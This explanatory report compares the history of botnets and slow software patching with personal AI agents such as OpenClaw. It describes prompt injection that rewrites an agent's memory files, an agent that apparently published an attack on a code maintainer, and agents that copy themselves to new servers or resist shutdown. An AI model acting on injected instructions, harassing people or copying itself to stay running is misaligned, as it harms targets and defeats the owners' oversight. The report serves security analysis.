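# Insecure home devices and servers as a precedent for individually run AI agents

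## What is being compared: botnet hosts and individually run agents

A botnet is a set of machines that someone other than their owners has infected with malware (malicious software) and uses as a group. When Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan advised internet providers on botnets in *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (2012), most infected machines were personal computers. The mix has since changed. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted four botnets totaling more than three million devices. Most were small connected devices such as video recorders, webcams and Wi-Fi routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

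Since early 2026, many people have also kept AI agents running on home computers and cheap rented servers. These agents use a language model to read the owner's email, edit files and send messages, often while nobody watches. Their owners are in roughly the same position as webcam owners, with a machine that is always on and seldom gets attention. This similarity raises the question of whether the history of botnets is a guide to what will happen with individually run agents.

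### How a machine joins a botnet

A host is the machine on which a bot (malware that takes orders) or an agent runs. It can pick up a bot when its owner does something, such as opening a file or visiting a malicious web page. An attacker can also infect it without any action by the owner, using a program that tries addresses across the internet until it finds an exposed service (a program that answers connections from anyone, often by mistake). The attacker's program then exploits an unpatched flaw or guesses the login. Guessing takes seconds if the manufacturer gave every unit the same default password. A worm is malware that repeats these steps from each new host, spreading without human help.

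Once installed, the bot connects to a control server and waits for the botnet's operator to send orders from it. One command reaches every host, and might be to flood a website with traffic until it stops responding (a distributed denial-of-service attack, or DDoS). The court documents behind the March operation attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to one botnet, Aisuru.

The control server is also the weak point. Early bots received commands over Internet Relay Chat, a chat system from the 1980s, and Livingood and colleagues note that such botnets were easy to shut down once somebody had identified the server. Operators responded with peer-to-peer designs, in which infected hosts relay commands to each other, and with encrypted traffic that is hard to tell from ordinary traffic.

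Besides launching attacks, an operator can send spam through the hosts or steal the data on them. Cryptojacking, the use of someone else's machine to mine cryptocurrency without permission, earns the operator money while the owner pays for the electricity. A residential proxy service routes customers' traffic through home internet connections, so their activity seems to come from an ordinary household. Operators can also sell access to other criminals, as those behind the four botnets did. The owner sees very little of this, because an infected device appears to keep working normally, according to *Botnet*, an explainer from the engineers' association IEEE.

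### How a personal agent works

A personal agent is a program, run by an individual, in which a language model uses the owner's accounts and tools to take actions over days or weeks. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying such systems, defines the wider class of autonomous agents as programs that keep their state between conversations, plan in several steps, call outside tools, and act without asking for approval at each step.

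The best-known example is OpenClaw, an agent framework, which is software that connects a language model to files, tools, memory and messages. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as a weekend project named Clawdbot. It took its present name on 29 January 2026, and by late April Li and colleagues put its monthly users above three million. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) points out that similar systems share the basic design of memory that survives between sessions, access to tools, and a link to chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

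Installation takes about five minutes, according to OpenClaw's *Getting started*. The owner runs one command on a laptop, a hobbyist's mini-computer or a rented server. OpenClaw's guide to one hosting company advertises "OpenClaw 24/7 for ~$5". At first the central program, the Gateway, runs only while the owner leaves its window open, but another command installs it as a background service. On a Linux server with the settings in OpenClaw's *Linux server*, the operating system then restarts the Gateway five seconds after a crash, and it keeps running even if the owner forgets about it.

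OpenClaw agents differ from one another mostly in the contents of a folder of plain text files. According to *Agent workspace*, a page of the project's documentation, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md the agent's persona and limits, USER.md the owner's preferences, and MEMORY.md what the agent should remember long term. The model keeps nothing between sessions, so the framework loads these files again each session. The agent can rewrite them, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that can change their own configuration. To move an agent to another computer, the owner copies the folder, points the new installation at it, and copies logins and past sessions separately. Unless the owner turns on isolation, the agent's tools can reach beyond the folder to the rest of the machine, and Li and colleagues note that these tools run with all the privileges of the owner's user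 account.

Inference, which means running a language model to produce output, takes computing power each time, and the owner usually buys it from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI rather than running the model on the host. The framework sends each request with an API key, a secret string that gives a program access to a paid model and identifies the account to bill. Li and colleagues found that the March 2026 version of OpenClaw stored these keys unencrypted on the host. An owner with powerful enough hardware can avoid needing a key by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run.

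The timer sets an agent apart from a chatbot more than any other feature. In the spring of 2026 OpenClaw called it the heartbeat. Every 30 minutes (every hour with some Anthropic logins), day and night unless the owner restricted the hours, the framework sent the model a standing prompt to read a checklist and follow it. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed all-clear phrase, which the framework discarded before the owner saw it. OpenClaw later folded the heartbeat into its general scheduler. First-time setup still creates a "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, and the owner still receives no message when a check finds nothing to report.

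A typical half hour therefore goes like this. The timer fires. The framework assembles the text files and the checklist into one prompt and sends it to the model company with the key. The model's output may include a command, say to list unread email. The framework runs the command on the host and sends the result back, and the exchange repeats until the model produces a final answer. Nobody has typed anything. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from a research group at Northeastern University, gives an example: when an email connection crashed, the lab's agents logged in again and updated their own settings at 3 AM, without a request from anyone. (The agents apparently helped to build the page, so it's a colourful source more than a careful one.)

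Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a common add-on that resembles a botnet's control server. *Form Without Function* (2026) documents how agents that join download an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. The instructions in that study only told agents to check the feed and perhaps comment or post. But whoever controls the file can send orders to every subscribed agent at once, as a botnet operator can.

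### Takeover, neglect and self-continuation

Talk of agents "becoming a botnet" tends to run together three situations that have different causes.

An attacker may take over the agent's host. This case most resembles a traditional botnet infection, but the attacker can gain more. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) reports that OpenClaw has full access to the owner's machine and connects to email and financial services. The attacker can install ordinary malware on the host, but can also use prompt injection, which does not work on a webcam. The model receives its instructions and outside material in the same stream of text, so an attacker can hide orders in an email or web page that the agent will read. Li and colleagues warn that these orders can include a change to SOUL.md or MEMORY.md, which then takes effect again after every restart. In that case, the host may contain an altered text file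 but no malware.

A loosely held agent, meaning a personal agent that has an owner in name but no day-to-day supervision, can do harm without an attacker. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used charting library called Matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an account that was apparently an OpenClaw agent. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026). About a week later, Shambaugh still described it as an agent "of unknown ownership" (The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). He had no way to find out who owned it until its operator came forward, which he describes in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database (*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026). Nothing in these accounts points to a break-in.

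Owners easily end up in this position. OpenClaw can prompt users for approval before running a command, but according to a Microsoft assessment cited by Li and colleagues, most users had chosen "allow always" for convenience.

The remaining case is an agent that keeps itself running, or copies itself, without its owner's approval. OpenClaw's defaults discourage this. *OpenLife* (2026) describes an experiment in agent autonomy that had to remove or invert several of them, including a clause against self-preservation. This also means that anyone who wants such an agent can build one from the stock parts. For copying, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a demanding definition: the agent must put a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, including the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An OpenClaw agent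 that rents its model has no weights to copy, but it could still send its text files and API key to a second server and start again there. That would not meet the definition, but the difference would matter little to whoever had to shut the agent down.

It also matters whether a person or the agent itself starts the copying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes people who deliberately deploy self-copying agents from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative, and acknowledges that current systems may not yet have a lasting motivation to do so. A self-copying agent that a person releases is a kind of worm, and worms have existed for decades, but there is no precedent for devices that pursue their own goals.

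One agent could pass through all of these situations, since a neglected agent is easier to take over and an attacker who controls it could order it to copy itself. The remedies still differ, because a security update may stop a takeover but won't make an owner who has lost interest look after the agent again.

### What an argument from precedent needs

Routers and agents both run unattended in people's homes, but this surface similarity proves little, because plenty of unattended devices never joined a botnet. For the precedent to apply, the causes that produced a large and lasting population of hijacked machines must also be present for agents, with nothing new blocking them.

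Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that many flaws in AI agents belong to classes of weakness long familiar from older systems. Their evidence comes from tests of two commercial products in 2025, not from agents in people's homes. A familiar flaw contributes to a botnet only if the fix also comes late, the owner doesn't notice, somebody can profit and nobody removes the malware. Some agents may well have a new barrier to that outcome, because an agent on a rented model stops working when the model company refuses its key, a dependence that webcams never had.

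Five questions bring out these causes, whether the machine in question is a router or an agent's host.

1. Who pays for the machine? The owner of an infected device buys it and pays for its power and connection, so each additional host costs the botnet's operator next to nothing. The owner of an agent pays for the host too, and usually for inference on top.

2. Who updates it? A developer can publish a security fix, but somebody has to install it. Patch lag is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given machine, and attackers work inside that gap. OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* gives the default for its automatic updater as off, which leaves the job to the owner.

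3. Who notices misuse? Livingood and colleagues thought internet providers unusually well placed to spot infected customers, since the traffic passes through their networks. With an agent, the model company may have the better view, because it receives the prompts. In Shambaugh's case the person who noticed was the target.

4. What is it worth to others? A hijacked camera offers bandwidth and a home internet address. An agent's host offers both, along with the owner's accounts and files and a key that charges someone else for inference.

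5. Who can clean it? Livingood and colleagues doubted that average users could remove a bot. The one cure they trusted, and not in every case, was to wipe the machine, reinstall everything with all patches, and restore the owner's files from a backup known to be clean. Skipping the patches invites reinfection, the return of malware to a cleaned machine whose weakness nobody repaired. Agents complicate the backup as well. OpenClaw recommends keeping a copy of the agent's text files in a private online repository. If an attacker altered MEMORY.md before the last copy, restoring it puts the attacker's instructions back on a freshly wiped machine. The repository keeps older versions too, so a careful owner could go back further, provided the owner can tell which version was the last good one.

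## Mirai and Conficker: how infected populations grow and why they last

Mirai is malware that infects small connected devices. Three people wrote it in 2016 to make money from the computer game Minecraft. Two of them, Paras Jha and Josiah White, ran a company that sold DDoS protection to owners of Minecraft servers. According to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a 2026 retrospective by Censys, which scans the internet for exposed machines, the company launched DDoS attacks itself to create demand and rented out attack time to others. Jha and White brought in Dalton Norman to help build and run the botnet used in the attacks.

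Conficker, the older of the two, is a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in late 2008. Researchers have measured both unusually well. Mirai is more useful for studying how an infected population grows, and Conficker for studying how slowly one shrinks after its operators have gone.

### How Mirai spread

Every infected device picked internet addresses at random, skipping a built-in list of networks, and tried to connect to each one over Telnet, an old protocol for logging in to a machine remotely. It sent connection requests without waiting for replies to earlier ones, so even a device with a weak processor could try many addresses.

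When a device responded, the bot tried to log in with ten username and password pairs drawn at random from the 62 in Mirai's published code. Many of these were factory settings for particular cameras, video recorders and routers. If a device's login was on the list, a bot had about a one-in-six chance of trying the right pair on any one visit, so with enough bots scanning, the device was soon broken into.

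After a successful login, the bot sent the device's address and the working password to a report server. A separate program, the loader, then logged in, identified the type of system and installed the version of the malware that matched the processor. The new bot deleted its own file, disguised its name in the list of running programs and shut down rival malware. It then waited for attack commands while scanning for more victims.

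None of this needed a flaw in the device's software or a mistake by the owner, other than leaving the password as it came.

### Growth, peak and decline

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) tracked the botnet from August 2016 to the end of February 2017. Its main data source was a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses set up to record whatever traffic arrives. Mirai's probes could be recognized because its scanner copied the target's address into a field that other programs fill with a random number. A random number would match the address only about once in four billion probes. The telescope recorded 116.2 billion Mirai probes.

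Counting devices from the probes was harder because internet providers reassign home addresses, so one camera can show up under many of them. The 55.4 million addresses in the data are therefore a poor measure of the botnet's size. The researchers instead counted the hosts that were scanning at the start of each hour.

The researchers also used internet-wide scans to help identify the infected devices. They got 1,028 samples of the code from decoy machines and a malware archive. Domain-name records helped them distinguish one operator's botnet from another's. A program posing as a bot collected 64,000 attack commands. Akamai, Google and Dyn, which had defended against Mirai's attacks or suffered them, contributed traffic records.

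On 1 August 2016 a single address at a US hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. The Mirai botnet appeared about 40 minutes later. Within a minute 834 devices were scanning, within ten minutes Mirai had infected 11,000, and within 20 hours it had infected 64,500. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated the initial doubling time at about 75 minutes, slower than the older worms Code Red (37 minutes) and Blaster (9 minutes). Growth must have slowed further, because going from 11,000 to 64,500 took most of a day and is only about two and a half doublings. The burst in the first minutes probably came from logins that the earlier scan had collected.

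In September the population levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. That was enough to hit the website of security journalist Brian Krebs with more than 600 gigabits of traffic per second, one of the largest attacks on record at the time. The individual devices were weak, and most scanned at an estimated rate below 250 bytes per second, about a six-thousandth of the rate of Slammer, an earlier worm that ran on far more capable machines.

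Infections peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November because Mirai had gained a way to spread that didn't depend on default passwords. On 26 November a new variant began to exploit a flaw in the service that internet providers use to manage their customers' routers remotely, which exposed a new group of devices, many of them in Europe. Deutsche Telekom soon patched its customers' routers, and the number of infections fell again.

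By late February 2017 about 100,000 infections remained. Three networks accounted for about 30% of the losses since September. Telefónica Colombia lost 38,589 bots, or 98.5% of its total, and the other two lost 90% and 80% of theirs. Antonakakis and colleagues read this as a sign that certain network operators had acted. If so, a few companies cleared tens of thousands of infections that the devices' owners had left in place. (Some providers went on to quarantine customers with infected devices.)

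Most of the identifiable devices were security cameras, digital video recorders and home routers. Mirai also targeted printers, storage boxes and TV receivers. The proportions are uncertain because only 31.5% of the responses to the scans revealed what the device was, and the mix depended heavily on which service responded. For example, cameras and recorders made up 36.8% of the responses from encrypted web pages, while routers made up 49.5% of those from file-transfer services. A few large manufacturers, including Dahua, Huawei and ZTE, accounted for much of the identifiable total, so a few companies' decisions about passwords strongly influenced which devices ended up in the botnet.

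### Why a reboot worked, but not for long

Mirai was about as easy to remove as malware can be. The bot deleted its own file and so existed only in the device's working memory. Any owner could remove it by switching the device off and on again, without special tools or skill.

But the reboot left the password unchanged. CISA's *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, therefore advised disconnecting the device, rebooting it, changing the password, and only then reconnecting it. Experts cited by Krebs on Security (2016) warned that a device with its old password could be reinfected within minutes.

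The telescope data allow a rough check of that warning. The telescope's 4.7 million addresses received 116.2 billion probes over seven months, or about one per address every twelve minutes. Each visit tried only ten of the 62 logins, so Mirai alone would have taken a little over an hour on average to infect a vulnerable device. The actual wait was shorter because Bashlight, another strain that used default passwords, was competing for many of the same devices.

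Mirai was erased whenever an infected device lost power, but its operators didn't need it to persist, because other bots would soon reinfect the device automatically. An attacker who alters a personal agent's memory file doesn't depend on reinfection, because the change survives a restart.

### A model of the infected population

A short equation shows what reinfection does to the total. Suppose there are N devices in all. V of them are vulnerable, and I of those are infected at a given moment. Then the number of infected devices changes over time according to

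dI/dt = βI(V − I)/N − γI

The first term is the rate of new infections. Each infected device makes β attempts per day on randomly chosen devices, and an attempt succeeds only if the target is vulnerable and not already infected, which has probability (V − I)/N. The second term is the rate of cleaning. Each day a share γ of the infected devices loses the malware, for instance through a reboot. A cleaned device is immediately vulnerable again, like a rebooted camera that still has its old password.

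Both parts of this model are standard. *Analysis of Contagion Dynamics with Active Cyber Defenders* (2023) gives the same equation for the case in which every device is vulnerable. *IoT Security* (2018) models Mirai's scanning using one number for all internet addresses and another for the vulnerable devices among them, but it doesn't include the cleaning of infected devices.

When very few devices are infected, their number grows exponentially at a rate of βV/N − γ. If that rate is negative, the malware dies out. Otherwise the infection spreads until new infections and cleanings balance. Setting the equation to zero and dividing by I gives the steady state:

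I* = V − (γ/β)N

If 100,000 devices are all vulnerable, with β = 2 and γ = 0.5 per day, the infection settles at 75,000 devices. People can lower that number by cleaning infected devices twice as fast or by repairing half of the 100,000 so that the malware no longer works on them.

| | Vulnerable (V) | Cleaning rate (γ) | Infected at steady state | Cleaned each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 0.5 | 75,000 | 37,500 |
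| Cleaning rate doubled | 100,000 | 1.0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Vulnerable devices halved | 50,000 | 0.5 | 25,000 | 12,500 |

Repair leaves half as many infections as faster cleaning does, whatever numbers are chosen. Halving V gives V/2 − (γ/β)N, which is exactly half of the V − 2(γ/β)N that results from doubling γ. (If either measure is enough to wipe out the malware, so is the other.) With the cleaning rate doubled, people clean 50,000 devices every day indefinitely, as the last column shows, and 50,000 are still infected. A clean-up campaign that measured success by the number of devices cleaned would therefore look very successful even though the infection persisted.

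The malware can die out even if some people never repair their devices. In the example, it dies out once V falls to 25,000, because so many of each bot's attempts then reach repaired devices that it can't replace itself before somebody cleans it. Vaccination protects unvaccinated people in the same way.

Mirai's history fits this model reasonably well. The infected population jumped when the router flaw of November 2016 raised V, then fell after Deutsche Telekom's patch lowered V again.

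Another botnet, Mozi, is a cleaner test because nobody seems to be running it any more. It spread through routers and video recorders from 2019, using weak passwords and old software flaws. Each infected device stored a copy of the malware and passed it on, so Mozi needed no central loader. In late 2023, either Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program. About two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen looked for remaining infections in *MoZombie* and found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day, not far below the roughly 17,000 that an earlier study counted in 2022.

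Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, yet the daily total stayed roughly level for months, as expected in a steady state where other devices continually replace those that drop out. The mean infection lasted 49 hours, which would correspond to a cleaning rate of about 0.5 per day, coincidentally the same as in the worked example. The wide gap between the mean and the median shows a weakness of the equation, which assumes a single cleaning rate for all devices. Some Mozi hosts remained infected throughout the study, while most recovered within a day.

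The equation also holds the number of vulnerable devices fixed. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) uses a larger model in which new devices join, old ones wear out, and a repaired device can become vulnerable again if its owner doesn't keep protecting it. A sharp rise in Mozi infections in Pakistan in September 2025 suggests that these additions matter. The number of attacking addresses at one internet provider there went from 4 to 1,014, although the malware hadn't changed and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that somebody had connected a batch of old or discontinued devices. Repairing existing devices lowers V only until new vulnerable ones replace them.

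### Conficker: clean-up after the operators left

Conficker exploited a Windows flaw that many users were slow to patch. Microsoft had released the patch shortly before the worm appeared in November 2008, and two months later a third of all machines still lacked it. A second version could also spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. Unlike Mirai, Conficker defended itself on the host by turning off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs and blocking access to security websites.

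Each infected computer generated a list of 250 web domains every day and tried to contact them for orders, so the operators needed to register only one. A group of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, worked out how the malware generated the list and began registering or blocking every domain in advance. They pointed the domains at a sinkhole, a server that records each infected machine that connects and sends it no orders. The operators regained part of the botnet in March 2009 and used it to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people, then largely abandoned it.

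In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to study how quickly people in 62 countries clean infected computers when no attacker is working against them. Like the Mirai researchers, they had to account for computers changing addresses, typically every 24 hours in Germany, so they counted the addresses seen per hour. They divided this count by the number of broadband subscribers in each country and dropped the weeks in which the sinkhole was offline. Then they fitted a curve to each country's data in which infections grow, level off at a peak, and then decline by a constant percentage.

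They had first tried epidemic models and given them up. The simplest models assume constant rates, which is hard to believe over six years. One that fitted reasonably well also assumed that cleaned machines never catch the worm again, which was false for some companies. In some countries, quite different combinations of rates fitted the data equally well. The equation above explains why repair does more than cleaning, but these problems make it unsuitable for estimating the cleaning rate of a real population.

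Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker after six years. After the peak, the number of infected machines in the typical country fell by 37% a year, taking about a year and a half to halve. The rate ranged from 23% in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. These are net figures, so cleaning may have been somewhat faster, with reinfection offsetting part of it. Even so, many of Conficker's hosts seem to have stayed infected throughout, whereas Mozi has lasted because devices are reinfected soon after losing it.

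Some governments and industry groups had set up national centers to speed up the cleanup of infected computers. Germany's, for example, identified infected customers, informed them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline. An OECD report listed six countries with active programs in late 2011: Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Asghari and colleagues compared countries with and without a center and found no visible difference in how fast infections declined (p = 0.54, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an effect).

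So few countries ran a center that the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German center told the researchers that much of the country's response to Conficker had taken place before the center opened. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands also confirmed that providers had received the data on infected customers, so a lack of information wasn't the obstacle there. The providers may have decided that a botnet without an operator wasn't worth contacting customers about. Asghari and colleagues think that decision was mistaken, because a computer that still has Conficker is vulnerable to other malware. They compared Conficker's logs with those of GameoverZeus, a more serious threat at the time, and found that 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in Conficker's logs. The overlap was 6% when they compared the logs day by day, which reduces the errors from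 changing addresses.

A country's level of technical development and rate of software piracy mattered more, together explaining 78% of the variation in peak infections per vulnerable Windows user. Other things equal, countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times those of countries with low piracy. One likely reason is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often switch off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable the copy. A correlation between countries can't prove this, but it fits what else is known about how machines caught the worm.

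In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected, so people who had the worm were less likely than average to replace or upgrade their computers. Two North American internet providers that had contacted customers on their own initiative told the researchers that some people ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. Persistent contact may still help, since infection peaks on those providers' networks were relatively low, and Finland, where providers and authorities have cooperated on notices since 2005, has had consistently low infection rates. But the machines still infected after a few years belong disproportionately to people who don't install updates, act on notices or replace their computers.

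### What became of Mirai's code

Mirai's creators published its source code at the end of September 2016, apparently to hide among imitators as investigators closed in. All three eventually pleaded guilty, but imitators did take up the code. Within five months, Antonakakis and colleagues could distinguish 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. The security firm Pulsedive has since counted 116 branches among more than 21,000 samples, according to Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth*.

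One of Mirai's latest descendants is Evooo1Bot, which Yi Ping (Cara) Lin of the security company Fortinet described on 13 August 2026. It had been attacking devices since July. According to *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026), it reuses the part of Mirai that floods targets with traffic and adds many features. Its operator can send 28 commands over an encrypted connection. It guesses passwords for SSH, the modern replacement for Telnet, and has a component that captures login details. It also exploits known flaws, and the ten that Lin observed in use date from 2007 to 2025.

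Lin considered the relay component the most important addition. It turns the device into a lasting proxy and lets the attacker reach further into the victim's network. A proxy can be useful at any time, whereas a Mirai bot in 2016 was useful mainly during an attack. It is unclear how far Evooo1Bot has spread because Fortinet did not say how many devices were compromised, according to The Record's *New Mirai variant adds stealth capabilities to notorious botnet code*.

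Mirai's descendants have also spread beyond cameras and routers. Akamai found a campaign, active since at least December 2025, that attacks both Tenda routers and n8n, a platform for automating tasks between programs. An n8n server resembles the host of a personal agent much more than a webcam does.

Still, most of the activity looks familiar. The security company Zscaler blocked more than 7.4 million malware transactions involving connected devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* that the two types are routers and cameras, and that Mirai accounted for 92.9% of the distinct malware files. The oldest flaw in the data, in Linksys routers, was 13 years old.

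These figures describe blocked attempts to attack Zscaler's customers, so they don't show how many devices are infected. A malware family that produces many slightly different files will also rank high in a count of distinct files. Zscaler's researchers think the traffic aimed at the Linksys flaw probably came from scans for equipment that might still be vulnerable. Scanning takes so little effort that an attacker can keep trying an old flaw even if it hardly ever works. Counts of the devices now online are better evidence of how many are still vulnerable.

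In July 2026, Censys counted more than 500,000 hosts running Boa, a web server that its developers abandoned in 2005. Boa often comes in the software kit supplied with a device's chips, and the company whose brand is on the device may not know it is there.

This supply helps botnets recover when the authorities seize their control servers. After the March 2026 operation, only 9% of the known control servers of Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, stayed active. Four months later, the number of reported servers was more than double its level before the operation, and Kimwolf, an offshoot of Aisuru, had split into competing botnets that also regrew. The Aisuru count comes from a public database that anyone can contribute to, so the evidence that the number rose is more reliable than the size of the increase.

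An owner who learned about these problems could change a password but could not remove Boa. Manufacturers ship the software on these devices as a single signed package, and the owner can't replace one part of it. Only a new release from the manufacturer can fix the flaw. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the product, the owner has to buy another one.

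## Nextcloud, WordPress and home routers: how fast owners install updates

Boa is an extreme case because its developers stopped fixing it two decades ago. Most software still gets fixes, and the number of vulnerable machines then depends on how quickly people install them. Researchers have measured that speed by scanning servers and websites and by recording traffic in people's homes. They have also phoned owners who were years behind on updates to ask why.

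### Half-life and the long tail

Patch lag varies so much between machines that a survival curve describes the population better than an average does. The curve gives S(t), the share of machines still vulnerable t days after a fix comes out. S starts at 1 and falls as owners install the fix. The half-life is the time S takes to reach one half.

In the simplest case, the owners who haven't updated yet do so at a constant daily rate λ. Then

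S(t) = e^(−λt)

and the half-life is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. A quarter of the machines are still vulnerable after two half-lives and about one in a thousand after ten. In the worked example for Mirai, the malware died out once only a quarter of the devices were vulnerable, so at a constant rate that would take two half-lives.

The rate is rarely constant, because quick owners update first, leaving mostly slow ones. Suppose 80% of owners have a half-life of one week and the other 20% have a half-life of two years. The half-life of the whole group is about ten days, but 14% of the machines are still vulnerable after a year. At a constant rate with the same half-life, practically none would be. The slow group forms the long tail of the curve, which matters more for a botnet than the half-life does.

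*Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (Prakash, Xie and Huang, 2022) plots how far home devices lag behind the newest version of cURL, a small program that many devices use to transfer data. The paper uses traffic that volunteers recorded in 4,562 homes between April 2019 and October 2021. Some devices reveal their cURL version in unencrypted web requests, and the paper compares it with the newest version available at the time. In half of the 621 cases, the device was at least 14 months behind.

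This can be read as a survival curve. A device that is 14 months behind lacks every fix released in those 14 months, so the share of devices at least t months behind is also S(t), the share that still lacks a fix t months after its release. S(14 months) is therefore about 0.5, which makes the half-life 14 months. Three devices, or 0.5% of the total, were about 12 years behind. At a constant rate, that share would be 2^(−144/14), or 0.08%, which is half a device.

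Three devices are weak evidence for a tail, but Prakash and colleagues found a similar shape for three other programs, as did earlier studies of ordinary computers. The sample includes computers and phones as well as smart-home devices. Volunteers who record their own network traffic are also probably more attentive than most owners.

### Nextcloud's scan of private servers

Nextcloud is software that lets people store and share files on their own server instead of with a company such as Dropbox. Its users resemble the owners of personal agents more than router owners do, because they chose to install the software and are responsible for maintaining it. Its founder, Frank Karlitschek, told Hall (2017), "You can't just install it and let it run for a few years," in *Open Source Cloud Storage Firm Finds Unsettling Number of Unpatched Instances Online*.

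In late 2016 the company behind Nextcloud began looking for outdated servers, including those running rival programs such as ownCloud, from which Nextcloud had split off. It got lists of servers from services such as Shodan, a search engine for machines on the internet, and checked which version each server was running. About two-thirds had known vulnerabilities, according to Nextcloud, which estimated that 200,000 such servers were online in all. An attacker could have taken over hundreds of them and easily downloaded the data on thousands more. The owners included hospitals, governments and political parties.

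Updating wasn't especially difficult. Karlitschek told Hall that it took one click or a single command, but somebody had to give it.

Nextcloud kept the results quiet to avoid attracting attackers, and asked national security agencies and volunteer groups to warn the owners. One organization emailed the full list of vulnerable addresses to all its customers, while others told nobody. Tens of thousands of owners did get a warning, and over 5% of them upgraded within ten days, which Nextcloud considered quite successful.

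Ten days after the warning, about 95% of owners had not upgraded (S(10) ≈ 0.95 on a survival curve). If owners had kept upgrading at that rate, half would have upgraded after roughly 135 days. It probably took longer, because the people most willing to act tend to act first. Some of the 5% who upgraded would have done so without a warning, but the company had no unwarned group to compare them with.

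Administrators of busy servers were the most likely to respond, so the upgrades protected more than 5% of users, and the servers not upgraded were disproportionately those that few people used. Nextcloud estimated that it had been unable to warn the owners of at least 50,000 more insecure servers.

### Websites and companies

Websites in general are no better maintained. *Our (in)Secure Web* (Demir, Urban and colleagues) tracked 5.6 million sites from January 2019 to June 2020, using monthly records of the software revealed by each site's front page. It identified 246 software products and counted a site's copy as outdated only if a newer release existed within the same major version, since moving to a new major version can be a large job.

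On average, 94% of the sites had at least one outdated product, and on 47% every product the researchers could check was outdated. Owners installed about 7% of the available updates each month. If that rate stayed constant, half of the available updates would be installed after nine or ten months. The average age of the software rose from 40 to 48 months during the study. If nothing had changed on any site, it would have risen by about 17 months, so updates and new sites offset about half of the ageing.

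Many of these updates were unrelated to security, and a site may not use the flawed part of a program. Demir and colleagues therefore describe about 95% as an upper bound on the share of sites with vulnerable software. They also found no evidence that popular sites ran newer software than obscure ones, although popular sites presumably have more money for maintenance.

Companies with security staff also leave some flaws open for months, and an attacker needs only one of them. In data from the security firm Detectify on 1,293 firms, 86% to 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). These figures count only flaws that are still open, so they don't show how long firms take to fix most flaws. A firm that fixed nine flaws out of ten within days and never fixed the tenth would produce similar figures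 after a few years, because the unfixed flaws would accumulate.

### The people behind outdated servers

Gröber, Lenau and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Privacy and Security in Private Clouds*, surveyed 1,505 people chosen to match the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. They estimated that at most 8.4% of Americans host a service for private use, such as a website, file storage or a password manager. The figure is an upper bound because the sample came from an online survey panel. Websites were the most common use, and most of them ran on home servers.

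In a follow-up survey of 589 people, the same researchers compared self-hosters with others of similar demographics. The self-hosters were more skilled at running computers and more likely to see themselves as "makers", but they were no more concerned about privacy. OpenClaw's five-minute installation requires much less skill, so the owners of personal agents may be less prepared for maintenance than self-hosters.

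Even self-hosters often approach security haphazardly. *To Cloud or not to Cloud* (Gröber, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 994 Nextcloud users and interviewed 41 of them, including 17 who used it privately. Some took exemplary care. Many others relied on firewalls and backups without considering which attacks these would stop, and some who lacked expertise traded favors with a friend who had it. In Gröber's slides, *Digital Sovereignity Through Self Hosting*, one private user described their own security as "probably woeful".

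The survey reached people through Nextcloud's newsletter and forum, so it probably missed most of those who had forgotten about their server. In *The (Un)usual Suspects*, Hellenthal, Gotsche and colleagues looked specifically for neglectful owners of sites that run on WordPress, the most widely used program for building and running websites. In April 2021 they checked German web addresses and found 774,862 WordPress sites whose version was visible. The owners of 184,571 of these sites, or 24%, had left an available minor update uninstalled for at least six months.

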